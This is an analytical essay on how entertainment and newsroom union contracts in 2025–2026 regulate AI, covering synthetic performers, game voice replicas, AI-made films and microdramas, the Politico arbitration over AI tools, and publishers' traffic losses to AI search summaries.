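This should work well for small roles but less well for leading ones. If a part takes one day to film, almost no producer would accept a month's delay to save $1,000 by using a synthetic performer. But suppose a synthetic lead would save a series $2 million. The producer can give notice during preparation, when a month's delay costs very little. If it expects a 30 percent chance of losing in arbitration and paying $3 million in damages, its expected loss is $900,000. It would still gain about $1.1 million, whereas a tax would have taken the whole $2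 million.

The uncertainty should also fade as each ruling shows producers what they can do. An early decision that required little of producers could remove much of the deterrent, while a large award against a studio would strengthen it. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, expects discussions about actual projects to help shape more concrete terms in the next contract.

Directors also secured AI terms in 2026. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* reports that their agreement reinforces their authority over AI-generated footage and requires employers to pay for training in the new tools.

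### Advertising has a price

Advertisers had already accepted something like the Tilly tax. SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract with the Joint Policy Committee (JPC), which bargains for advertisers and agencies, runs for three years from April 1, 2025. SAG-AFTRA said the contract's AI terms "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers".

According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) detailed summary, an advertiser may not choose a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". If it uses one in a commercial that also shows a human actor covered by the agreement, it must pay one and a half session fees into the union's benefit funds, plus the fees normally due for showing the commercial. A session fee is what an actor earns for a day's work on a commercial.

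If no covered actor appears on camera, the contract sets no price, so the advertiser and the union have to bargain over the amount. This is a serious gap, because AI can save the most money on commercials with no actors at all.

The ban on choosing a synthetic performer to save money is also difficult to enforce. As with the Eastern Illinois clause on layoffs caused by AI, the union has to prove the employer's motive, and an advertiser can nearly always give a creative reason. If the union proves that the motive was to save money, the advertiser pays the benefit funds what a human would have earned, which is a weak deterrent even for an advertiser that expects to lose.

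The advertising contract restricts AI training more tightly than the film agreements do. Advertisers need the union's consent to train generative AI on covered performances or to let anyone else do so. Studios only have to give notice and discuss certain licenses.

The union also has some power over firms that haven't signed its agreements, because its rules forbid members to let anyone use their replicas in work those agreements don't cover. An advertiser that wants a famous member's voice therefore can't legitimately get it without signing, much as record companies couldn't hire union musicians during the 1942 recording ban. The rule doesn't constrain an advertiser that is willing to use a voice nobody recognizes.

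### One role under two contracts

An actor might play a bartender with a few lines, a role that takes one day to film. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) lists a minimum film rate of $1,283 a day from July 1, 2026. If the actor played the same bartender in a commercial that ran on streaming services for a year, the employer would pay $10,000 in use fees and an assumed session fee of $850. Employers that bargain through the JPC also contribute 19.95 percent of an actor's pay to benefit funds.

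| Who plays the bartender | Film | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Human actor | $1,283, plus residuals | About $13,000 |
| Replica of an actor who isn't otherwise in the production | Consent, at least $1,283, plus residuals | Consent and about $13,500 |
| Synthetic performer alongside human actors | No set price; value test and about a month of bargaining | About $11,500, paid to benefit funds |
| Synthetic performer with no human on camera | Same as above | Amount left to bargaining |

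The film figures leave out benefit contributions, and the commercial figures leave out holding fees, which an advertiser pays to keep the right to use a commercial. The synthetic bartender costs about $1,500 less than the actor in the commercial because the benefit percentage applies only to the one and a half session fees. The advertiser may also save on casting, travel and filming, but it has to pay for the software. So the contract removes most of what an advertiser would save on performers' pay by using a synthetic performer, but not any savings on production.

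In the film, the studio owes nothing if it can show enough added value and the union fails to win a payment in bargaining. Otherwise it risks damages of unknown size to save $1,283. Few studios would take that risk for one bartender, although they might for a whole cast of minor characters.

Using an actor's replica can cost a studio more than hiring the actor. Suppose the bartender's scenes take five days to film, and the studio hires an actor for one day and uses a replica for the other four. On a plain reading of the 2023 formula, it owes the day rate five times, or $6,415. Hiring the same actor for the week would cost at least $4,456. The replica makes financial sense only if it saves enough on sets and crew to make up the difference. However, the studio estimates how many days the actor would have worked. It must do this in good faith, using objective criteria, but a low estimate would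 reduce what it owes.

When a commercial uses a synthetic performer, the payment goes to benefit funds that help pay for union members' health care and pensions. The actor who would have played the part gets no wage. The musicians' union accepted a similar exchange in 1944, and its fund did little to replace the jobs lost to recordings.

### The video game agreement

Game performers struck for 11 months over AI. Their union set out the main disagreement in a March 2025 chart (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). It wanted to protect performers whenever a company used a replica, no matter when or where the company had obtained the original recording. The companies offered protection only for work done after the agreement was signed, which would have let them copy voices from old games or public videos without consent or pay.

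Some developers signed separately with the union during the strike. SAG-AFTRA said that by late April 2025 it had more than 195 games under interim or low-budget agreements. Most of the best-known publishers held out, but the interim deals gave union members some work and showed that some developers could accept the union's AI terms.

Members approved the final agreement in July 2025 with 95.04 percent of the vote, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. The agreement raised pay by 15.17 percent immediately and provides a further 3 percent raise in each of the next three Novembers, for a total of about 26 percent. It expires on October 31, 2028.

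Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reports that the AI terms require companies to get written consent and explain how they will use a replica. Companies pay for a replica's dialogue by the line, at about ten words per line. For most uses, they can't obtain consent for future games when they first hire a performer, so someone who badly needs the job doesn't have to agree to replica use in later games to get it. Replicas made from nonunion material, or by prompting an AI system with a performer's name, also require consent and bargaining in most cases. On that point, the union seems to have won at least part of what it went on strike for.

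The minimum payment for a replica that makes up speech during play is seven and a half times the normal rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. One payment may cover thousands of conversations, so the maker of a popular game could still spend far less per line than it would on recording an actor.

Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, but Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reports an exception for replicas already built into a game to generate speech live. Those characters keep talking to players during the strike, which gives the company less reason to settle.

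### Do covered employers obey?

The best-known dispute began in May 2025, while game performers were still on strike, when Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader to *Fortnite*. The character talked with players in a voice modeled on that of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before and whose family had given permission. SAG-AFTRA nonetheless filed an unfair labor practice charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector bargaining law. The union accused the company of replacing human performers' work with AI without telling the union or bargaining over it.

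The charge was only an accusation, and it rested on the general legal duty to bargain instead of on an AI clause. The case also shows a limit of consent rules. Other actors had voiced Vader in games by imitating Jones. A consent rule lets a voice's owner or the owner's heirs agree to a replica and be paid for it, but it gives nothing to the actor who would otherwise have had the job.

Culture Slate's *SAG-AFTRA Agrees To End Year-long Video Game Strike* lists Llama among the nine companies that made the July 2025 agreement. Within 90 days of a game's release, companies bound by it must report which characters used a replica and how they calculated the pay, which gives the union a record to check. Enforcing the writers' terms is harder, because an executive can paste AI-generated text into notes and a writer may never find out. The WGA asks members to report AI they encounter at work and tells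 them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, which it regards as giving away written material for free.

There is very little evidence on whether studios obey the 2023 rule on synthetic performers. If studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical in the spring of 2026, as the studio sources said, the studios had had little chance to break the rule. The first useful evidence on the new clause will come from productions that want to use a synthetic performer.

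### Actors who wanted a ban

Some actors consider anything short of a complete ban on AI performers a failure by their union, according to FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*. They argue in part that by agreeing to rules for using synthetic performers, the union accepts that studios will use them.

Actors can also be under pressure to consent. Under the commercials contract, an actor whom the advertiser first asks for consent on the day of filming may refuse in good faith and still receive that day's pay. But the advertiser may then end the job, which gives an actor who needs work a reason to agree. Film studios now need an "articulable business reason" to request a scan, but they don't have to volunteer it.

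Crabtree-Ireland acknowledges that members fear widespread AI use would severely reduce jobs for working-class actors. He responds that companies face uncertainty too and take a risk whenever they use a synthetic performer. TheWrap thought no union could negotiate an outright ban.

Screen Daily reported that 91.4 percent of votes favored ratification, on a turnout of 19.3 percent. This means fewer than one in five eligible members voted for the contract and fewer than one in fifty voted against it. The vote doesn't show how most members feel, because low turnout could mean that they were content or that they doubted their vote would change anything.

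The critics are probably right that a ban would protect more roles on covered productions, at least at first. But as the technology improved, a ban would cost studios more and give firms it didn't bind a bigger advantage. The value test lets studios use synthetic performers where they help most, so studios have less reason to demand its removal in 2030. The price in advertising comes up for renewal sooner, when the commercials contract expires on March 31, 2028.

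## Productions made outside the Hollywood agreements

Screen work can fall outside the 2026 terms in several ways. A new company can make a film without signing the agreements. A studio bound by them can send work abroad or to a contractor they don't cover. Audiences can also take up a format that the agreements barely cover, as they have with serials made for phones. Fully AI-generated features have attracted the most attention, but the phone serials look like the more serious threat to coverage.

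### Feature films without a cast

In May 2026 Higgsfield, an AI video company in San Francisco, presented *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy made entirely on its platform. The company told Screen Daily that the film cost under $500,000 and that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan, made it in about two weeks. The filmmakers had developed the script over several years. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports a computing cost of $400,000. It also corrects the widespread report that the film premiered at the Cannes Film Festival. Higgsfield showed it at a side event nearby.

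Most of the computing went to failed attempts. For the first 25 minutes of the film, the team generated 16,181 clips to get 253 finished shots, or about 64 clips per shot. If the rest went the same way, each clip cost about $6.50 and each finished shot about $416. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, compared the process to a slot machine and said some scenes with several characters still took hundreds of attempts.

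*Dreams of Violets*, which screened at New York's Tribeca Festival in June, supposedly cost far less. It dramatizes the killing of Iranian protesters in January 2026. According to a press release from its maker, "Fountain 0's 'Dreams of Violets' to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival," Ash Koosha generated the film at night over two months while holding a day job, his brother Pooya handled post-production, and the total cost was $2,000. That figure can't include a normal wage for either of them, or the cost of developing the company's own software. Even so, the film would still have been very cheap if Ash Koosha had been paid $50 an hour for four hours a night over 60 nights, which would have added $12,000.

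The third feature, *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, came from an established producer, Bona Film Group. It opened in Chinese cinemas on October 23, 2026, on a budget of $1.5 million, according to *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026). *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office* (Chen, 2026) gives a vaguer and possibly much higher budget of "tens of millions of yuan". It also reports that the film had taken about $213,000 by October 29, when it was filling 0.2 percent of seats. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) reports that ticket sales did not cover the fees for running the AI models.

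| Film | Reported cost | Who made it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind* | About $500,000 | 15 people, about two weeks of production | Side event at Cannes; hostile comments on the trailer |
| *Dreams of Violets* | $2,000 | Two brothers, two months | Tribeca screening |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | $1.5 million | Bona Film Group | $213,000 in its first week |

The cost figures for the first two films come from companies with an AI product or method to promote, as does Mashrabov's estimate that a conventional version of *Hell Grind* would cost around $50 million. But even if the two films actually cost ten times the reported amounts, a small company could afford to make them.

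### What the agreements add to a cheap film

Hollywood productions can also use the tools behind these films. CGMagazine's *Meet Hell Grind, The First Feature Film* reports that the team used Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. After ByteDance released it in February 2026, users made a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, and the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, accused the company of infringing copyright on a massive scale. Hollywood productions nevertheless already use models from ByteDance and Higgsfield, according to Ganglani.

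Covered studios can also do much of this under the agreements. Ben Affleck said he used AI for "lots of things" in *Animals*, the thriller he directed for Netflix, released in October 2026. A covered studio can generate a burning city or a Tibetan temple without bargaining over a synthetic performer. The main advantage left to firms outside the agreements is that they can do without actors and writers.

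Avoiding actors' pay matters more as other production costs fall. If *Hell Grind* had hired actors for its four leads for 20 days each, at the union's minimum film rate of $1,283 a day, they would have cost about $103,000, or a fifth of the film's reported budget. On a $50 million film, the same pay would be 0.2 percent of the budget. By Marshall's rules, the larger share could make an unchanged actors' contract much harder to sustain. The union offers lower minimums for low-budget films, which reduces the problem but also reduces actors' pay.

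Particle6, the London production company behind the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood, is also not bound by the Hollywood agreements. Eline Van der Velden, the Dutch actor and producer who runs it, created the character through its AI talent studio, Xicoia. Particle6 can cast Norwood in its own films without asking an American union, but a studio covered by the agreements has to satisfy the synthetic-performer clause to cast her. The clause closes off some of the best-paid work to Particle6, even though the company never signed it.

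### Work that covered studios place elsewhere

Netflix used generative AI in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series, to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with standard effects tools. He also said the series could not otherwise have afforded it.

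If so, the scene probably took little work away from anyone, because the production would otherwise have made a cheaper scene. The same method could still replace effects artists on a series that would otherwise have hired them. Hollywood's agreements with writers and actors would not prevent this even in Los Angeles, because they don't set terms for effects artists, most of whom have worked without a union contract. Long before generative AI, studios were sending effects work to London, Vancouver, Montreal and Mumbai for tax credits and lower wages.

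A studio can also buy a finished film from an outsider. The union's protections against synthetic performers apply to employment under its own agreement, so a streaming service that licensed a finished film like *Hell Grind* would probably owe the union nothing. This seems easier than moving a production abroad to avoid those protections, since the studio can see whether the film is good before buying it.

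Producers who want American stars will find it harder to avoid the Hollywood agreements by filming abroad, because SAG-AFTRA's Global Rule One forbids members to work anywhere in the world for a producer that hasn't signed with the union. The rule doesn't hinder a local-language series with local actors.

The AI terms are a minor reason to film abroad, and foreign government refunds matter far more to a producer comparing costs. If a government refunds a quarter of a $40 million budget, the producer saves $10 million. Replacing 300 days of acting at the minimum day rate with synthetic performers would save about $385,000 before residuals and benefits.

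### Serials made for phones

Microdramas, also called verticals, are serials made in vertical format for phone screens, with chapters that usually last less than two minutes. In China, AI generated over 95 percent of the more than 120,000 microdramas released in the first quarter of 2026, up from almost none a year earlier, according to the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, as cited by Ganglani. The cheapest cost about $3,000 to make.

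If those figures are right, fewer than 6,000 of the new titles were made conventionally. The figures don't show how many people watched each title or how many actors lost work, since producers may have added AI titles on top of the usual number of filmed ones. But a shift this fast would be over well before a four-year contract came up for renewal.

The 2026 film and television agreement does very little about microdramas. As the Association of Talent Agents summarizes it, if an AMPTP company starts producing them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for a meeting to discuss terms. If the two sides don't agree, the union may publish recommendations for performers negotiating individually. Until then, a microdrama from an AMPTP company falls under older terms for internet programs, which leave pay open to negotiation and omit many of the usual protections. This is weaker than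 a notice-and-bargain clause because the studio can launch the programs before bargaining.

SAG-AFTRA has had more success by offering producers a separate contract. Its Verticals Agreement, introduced in October 2025, covers productions shot in the United States with budgets of up to $300,000 and no more than 30 days of filming. *SAG AFTRA Releases Vertical Series Agreement for Microdrama Productions* (James, 2026) reports that the agreement sets minimum day rates and requires pension and health contributions. A year later, the union had signed dozens of productions in a business that had been largely nonunion, and James Franco, Mario Lopez and Taye Diggs had appeared in vertical microdramas, according to *How SAG-AFTRA Is Dragging Hollywood Into the Vertical Microdrama Boom* (Patton, 2026). SAG-AFTRA's *The Long and Short of Verticals* (2026) names several companies, including the studio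 Knockout Shorts and the streaming platform CandyJar.

In November 2026, 27 writers at DramaWave became the first full-time writing staff at a microdrama studio to join the Writers Guild (Fuster 2026, *Writers Guild Unionizes First Microdrama Studio*). Initial pay for such work is fully negotiable, but the employer must add 27.75 percent for health, pension and parental leave (WGA, *Going Guild*). The directors' union, the DGA, also lets employers hire its members for verticals at negotiable rates, under terms it first won in 2007–08 for short videos made for phones and websites (DGA 2025).

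The flexible pay helps explain these gains in coverage, but the gains are limited to producers that still want to hire people. Modest day rates won't persuade a company that pays $3,000 for a complete AI serial to sign a contract for productions costing up to $300,000. The American contracts will face a much harder test if American viewers take to AI serials as Chinese viewers have.

### Synthetic and nonunion voices in games

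Developers often add voices to a game before they have a budget. A developer looking for money may build a short playable section and use a synthetic voice to fill in the dialogue quickly. If investors like the section, the developer has less reason to hire an actor afterwards.

In November 2026, SAG-AFTRA introduced its Pre-Funding Pitch Interactive Media Agreement, which covers game trailers, demos and playable prototypes made only to raise production money, according to Kerr's *SAG-AFTRA debuts new media agreement covering early prototypes and sizzle reels* (2026). Developers can't use it for crowdfunded games. VGC's *Union actors could appear in early game demos, under new SAG-AFTRA plan* (2026) suggests that the union hopes a known actor will help a game find backers, and notes that the agreement also keeps developers from going nonunion.

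The union had already written contracts for much of the rest of the market for smaller games. SAG-AFTRA's *New Fourth Tier Opens Up Independent Interactive Media Agreement* describes terms for independent games with budgets from $250,000 to $30 million. In 2025 the union added contracts for student projects and game jams, events where people build a game in a few days. The chair of its negotiating committee, Sarah Elmaleh, wanted developers to become "accustomed to union talent and process from day 1 of their career", as quoted in Animation Magazine's *SAG-AFTRA Announces New Video Game Agreements for Students and Game Jams* (2025).

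All of these contracts are voluntary, and a developer who is happy with a synthetic voice can ignore them. Players may buy the game anyway. Embark Studios, a Swedish developer, used synthetic speech based on recordings of actors it had paid in *Arc Raiders*, a shooting game released in October 2025. Some reviewers objected strongly, but the game sold more than four million copies within weeks. Players might care more about the voices in a game built around its characters than in one about shooting robots.

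### Why Los Angeles has lost work

Los Angeles lost a lot of production before any of the AI features appeared. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) cites a county analysis that found theatrical film production in Los Angeles County fell 52 percent between 2019 and 2025, and entertainment employment has fallen 36 percent since 2022. These figures overstate the national loss to the extent that work moved to places like Georgia and New Jersey.

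On-location filming in Los Angeles continued to decline in 2026. FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates filming permits, counted 4,171 shoot days in the third quarter, about 210 fewer than a year earlier, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). The number fell even though California's expanded tax credit was supporting far more production than before.

The missing work has several explanations unrelated to AI. Streaming services ordered huge numbers of series while competing for subscribers, then cut back when investors wanted profits. The cable channel FX counted 599 scripted series in the United States in 2022 and 516 in 2023. The 2023 strikes stopped most scripted production for months. Foreign governments and other states offered subsidies, and California did not raise its credit from $330 million to $750 million a year until 2025. Spending has also fallen internationally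 (Fuster, 2026, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*), so some of the missing work has not gone anywhere else.

The timing suggests that AI played a small part, at least until 2025. Video models could not produce usable footage for a feature when most of the decline began. On-location filming in Los Angeles fell by about 12 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (Fuster, 2026) attributes this to the departure of reality television, while dramas that employ many people were still filming there. If the AI terms were driving production away, dramas should have left first, since they use far more actors and writers. But California's tax credit favors dramas and could be enough to keep them there.

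No study seems to have isolated AI's share of the losses. In late 2023, the consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives for the Animation Guild and other groups, and estimated that AI would affect about 204,000 American jobs within three years. This forecast relied on executives' expectations and included jobs that might change without being lost. A better test would compare employment in occupations that AI can replace with employment in those it can't, on productions with similar budgets and subsidies.

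The employment figures are poor evidence that firms outside the agreements have undermined them. But lost work weakens the unions' bargaining position whatever its cause, as the writers found with their health fund in 2026.

### What holds outsiders back

A famous actor can still sell a film, but Global Rule One bars union members from working for producers that haven't signed a union agreement. The largest studios also control much of the distribution these producers need. Neither obstacle matters much to a microdrama company, which can release a serial through its own app and advertise it on social media. Studios could also become the outside producers' best customers, since they already buy many finished films.

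The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control over an AI system's output to make them its authors. A competitor might therefore be free to copy images from a generated film. But the office also said that copyright can protect the parts a human wrote and a human's creative selection and arrangement of generated material. *Hell Grind* had a script that Higgsfield describes as human-driven, and its team picked 253 shots from more than 16,000 clips. A court could well protect the script and the edited film but not the individual shots. This uncertainty matters more to a studio that hopes to sell sequels and toys for decades than to someone who spent $3,000 on a serial that people will stop watching within a month.

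**Awards.** The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which gives the Oscars, said in April 2025 that using AI neither helps nor harms a film's chances of a nomination. It told voters to consider how central a human was to the creative work. That guidance should deter producers of prestige dramas from replacing a lead actor with AI, but most films have no realistic chance of an Oscar.

The strongest obstacle may be that people don't want to watch AI films. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the Chinese public is highly skeptical of AI in major features, though it accepts AI in short ones. *Sanxingdui* fits that description. Fortress of Solitude, a minor entertainment site, described similar hostility to a trailer for *Hell Grind* that about 42,000 people had watched.

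It isn't clear that viewers were rejecting AI itself. One man who saw *Sanxingdui* told Chen that it had a heavy "AI flavor", but also that its plot was scattered. People in the industry mostly blamed the storytelling, and plenty of films with human casts fail for the same reason. If the problem is quality, better models and more experienced filmmakers could fix it within one contract term.

Experiments with other art forms suggest that much of the preference for human-made work depends on knowing who made it. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked about 1,600 people to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by an early version of ChatGPT, and they were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, but gave any poem lower marks if they had been told a machine wrote it. Music seems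 similar. In 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries. 97 percent failed to identify which were AI-generated, but 80 percent wanted services to label such music clearly.

A poem or a song is easier to imitate than a two-hour performance, and some people see a film for a particular actor. Still, these results suggest that the preference may offer actors little protection once AI films look convincing, because firms outside the agreements have little reason to disclose how they made their films and the agreements can't require them to.

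## Newsroom agreements and competition from AI-written answers

Someone who wants to know what Congress did yesterday can read a newspaper's account or ask a chatbot, which may well base its answer on that account. The chatbot's owner competes for the newspaper's readers but employs few or no reporters, so a journalists' union can't organize it the way the actors' union organized some microdrama producers. American journalists have still won contract terms on AI from dozens of publishers, and they have enforced them at Politico.

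### The Politico arbitration

Politico covers American politics and sells a subscription service, Politico Pro, to people who work on policy. Its journalists belong to the PEN Guild, a unit of the NewsGuild, which represents about 27,000 American media workers. The PEN Guild reached its first contract with Politico in 2024 after 20 months of talks, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The contract runs for three years.

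The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes the main AI terms. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must meet the newsroom's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

Politico broke these terms almost immediately. In August 2024, during the Democratic National Convention, it put unedited, AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage. It did the same for the vice-presidential debate that fall. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). Politico later removed the errors without publishing corrections.

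The second tool, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Pro subscribers could ask about a policy subject and get a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to Politico's journalism. No editor saw the report first. One report described *Roe v. Wade*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law. Staff also asked the tool about lobbying groups they had made up. It produced a plausible account of what the "Basket Weavers Guild" wanted from Congress, as Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* reported.

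The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, before Report-Builder existed, so they can only have concerned Live Summaries. By the hearing on July 11, 2025, the case covered both tools. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor in chief, testified that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and journalists did not review its reports. He argued that the newsroom's standards therefore did not apply to it (Roush 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*), but he admitted that he would not publish some of its output as articles.

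If this defense had worked, a publisher could have avoided a human-oversight clause by leaving humans out of the process. The clause would then have covered the tools journalists use but not the products most likely to replace their work.

On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union on both tools. He found that Politico had not given proper notice, bargained or provided human oversight. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The two sides then spent about six months negotiating a remedy. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and never to bring back Live Summaries.

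The union got both tools withdrawn, but it took 21 months from its first grievance. Report-Builder seems to have stayed online for about 14 of those months. A publisher whose product made money quickly might have found the delay worth the legal costs.

### What the ruling did not decide

The arbitrator did not say that Politico may never publish AI-written text. He also did not decide what happens if Politico gives notice, bargains without reaching agreement and then launches a tool. Another arbitrator doesn't have to follow his reasoning, and the shutdown itself came from a settlement.

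The case also wasn't about lost jobs. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, said in the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* that her union had not seen layoffs due to AI. The contract requires higher severance pay if AI causes layoffs. In press releases, the union said it represented over 270 journalists in December 2025 and over 225 in May 2026, without explaining the difference.

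The accuracy finding will matter less as the tools improve, but the requirement for human oversight applies however accurate they are. Suppose oversight means that an editor reads each report before a subscriber sees it, that this takes 15 minutes, and that subscribers request 1,000 reports a day. Politico would need about 31 editors working eight-hour shifts, and subscribers would wait for something a chatbot gives them in seconds. On that reading, the clause nearly bans any product that answers readers' questions live. Politico could argue at the next dispute that checking a sample is enough.

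### How other newsroom clauses compare

The NewsGuild had 58 contracts with AI language in early 2026, according to *It's in Your Contract* from its parent union, CWA. By July, the NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, put the number between 85 and 90, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). These totals include contracts that require meetings as well as those that impose a ban, without distinguishing between them. The NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* gives examples of how much the clauses vary.

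| Employer | What the clause requires | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The New Republic | Staff may use AI as an aid but not as the primary tool for creating editorial work; no layoffs, pay cuts or filling of vacancies through AI | Use AI for research and other help |
| Politico | 60 days' notice, bargaining, ethical standards and human oversight | Introduce a tool after bargaining, if people oversee it |
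| Ziff Davis | Labels on AI content in publications that carry union members' bylines | Publish as much labeled AI content as it likes, under this clause |
| New York Times (technology staff) | A committee that discusses AI twice a year if the union asks | Introduce any tool, as far as this clause is concerned |

The New Republic's rule on vacancies is unusually valuable because it protects positions left vacant by retirements, which Eastern Illinois University's clause does not.

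Small changes in wording can remove much of a clause's effect. In early 2026 McClatchy, a large newspaper chain, crossed out a proposed sentence requiring human direction and review of any content "created" by generative AI, and suggested covering only content "substantially created" by it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). With that wording, McClatchy could have argued that a story it had fed through a chatbot was still substantially the reporter's.

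Employers have made some concessions. The Seattle Times struck out all of its union's AI proposals in the spring of 2026. By September it had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union said copy editors and photographers still had no protection (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). The New York Times and its newsroom union were still in dispute over AI that month (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

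### Union and nonunion papers with the same owner

The competitors not bound by these agreements include many publishers whose journalists have no union contract. In 2022, about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Columbia Journalism Review cites.

No study seems to have systematically compared AI use in union and nonunion newsrooms. McClatchy offers a small comparison because it has about 30 papers, 13 of them without a union as of September 2026, and makes its unions bargain separately. In 2026 it introduced a "content scaling agent", a tool based on Anthropic's Claude that turns reporters' stories into summaries and versions for different audiences. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that labels on those stories at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union then,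 named the journalist who did the reporting. Labels at the Sacramento Bee, whose contract included AI terms, named an editor instead because its reporters withheld their bylines.

The contracts had less effect on whether McClatchy used AI at all. Several unions filed grievances saying the company had not given the notice their contracts required, normally 30 days. No ruling on these grievances seems to be public. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a technical analysis which found that AI-generated content made up as much as 20 percent of articles at the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, both of which have unions.

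But the bylines helped the union expand. Every journalist at the Centre Daily Times signed a union card after McClatchy put their names on AI-produced stories, according to The NewsGuild's *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening*. By August they had ratified an agreement that lets them withhold their bylines without penalty. A firm's use of AI can therefore lead workers without a union agreement to seek one. Coverage also grew in Maine, where a contract ratified in November 2026 extended AI protections to papers previously without a contract and now covers nearly 200 people (Phillips, in *News Guild of Maine Ratifies Historic, Expanded Contract*).

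### AI-written news

By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 1,271 websites that publish AI-generated news with almost no staff. The count is weak evidence of competition, since many of these sites may have hardly any readers.

Ordinary newspapers publish AI-written text too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,000 articles that about 1,500 papers put online that summer. Pangram, a program that estimates whether software wrote a text, flagged about 9 percent of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers, at certain newspaper groups, and in topics such as weather. Of the 100 flagged articles the researchers read, only five disclosed the use of AI.

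This is the best available measure, though two of the researchers founded the company that makes Pangram, and the figure is more than a year old. The figure also can't distinguish between a reporter using AI to polish a paragraph and a publisher using AI to do a reporter's job. The study compared papers by owner and size, but not by whether they had a union.

Publishers not bound by these agreements could save a lot of labor. The Reuters Institute mentions Nick Lichtenberg, a Fortune editor who used AI to produce more than 600 stories. A conventional reporter writing one story a day would need about two and a half working years to produce that many. But a publisher gains from the extra stories only if people find them, and search engines increasingly answer readers' questions directly.

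### How much traffic publishers have lost

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source within the summary 1 percent of the time.

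If the summaries caused the whole difference, they would have reduced total clicks by only about 7 percent, because most searches still had no summary. If half of all searches had one, the loss would be about 20 percent. The true effect could be smaller, because Google tends to show summaries for questions with short factual answers, which might attract fewer clicks anyway. Google disputed the study's methods.

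Publishers' own figures were similar at first. Digital Content Next, an American trade group, surveyed 19 of its members about visits from Google search over eight weeks in May and June 2025. The median fall from a year earlier was 10 percent overall, 7 percent for news brands and 14 percent for other brands.

Later losses were much bigger. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that Google search visits to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States. The United States held a presidential election in November 2024, so the American figure probably exaggerates the decline. Even so, a fall that large would hurt any publisher that relies on advertising.

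These losses fit only part of the erosion argument. Publishers are losing readers to an outside firm, but they would lose them with or without an AI clause, because search summaries take readers from union and nonunion papers alike. Removing the AI article from Politico's union contract would not make Google send Politico more readers.

### Job losses and their stated causes

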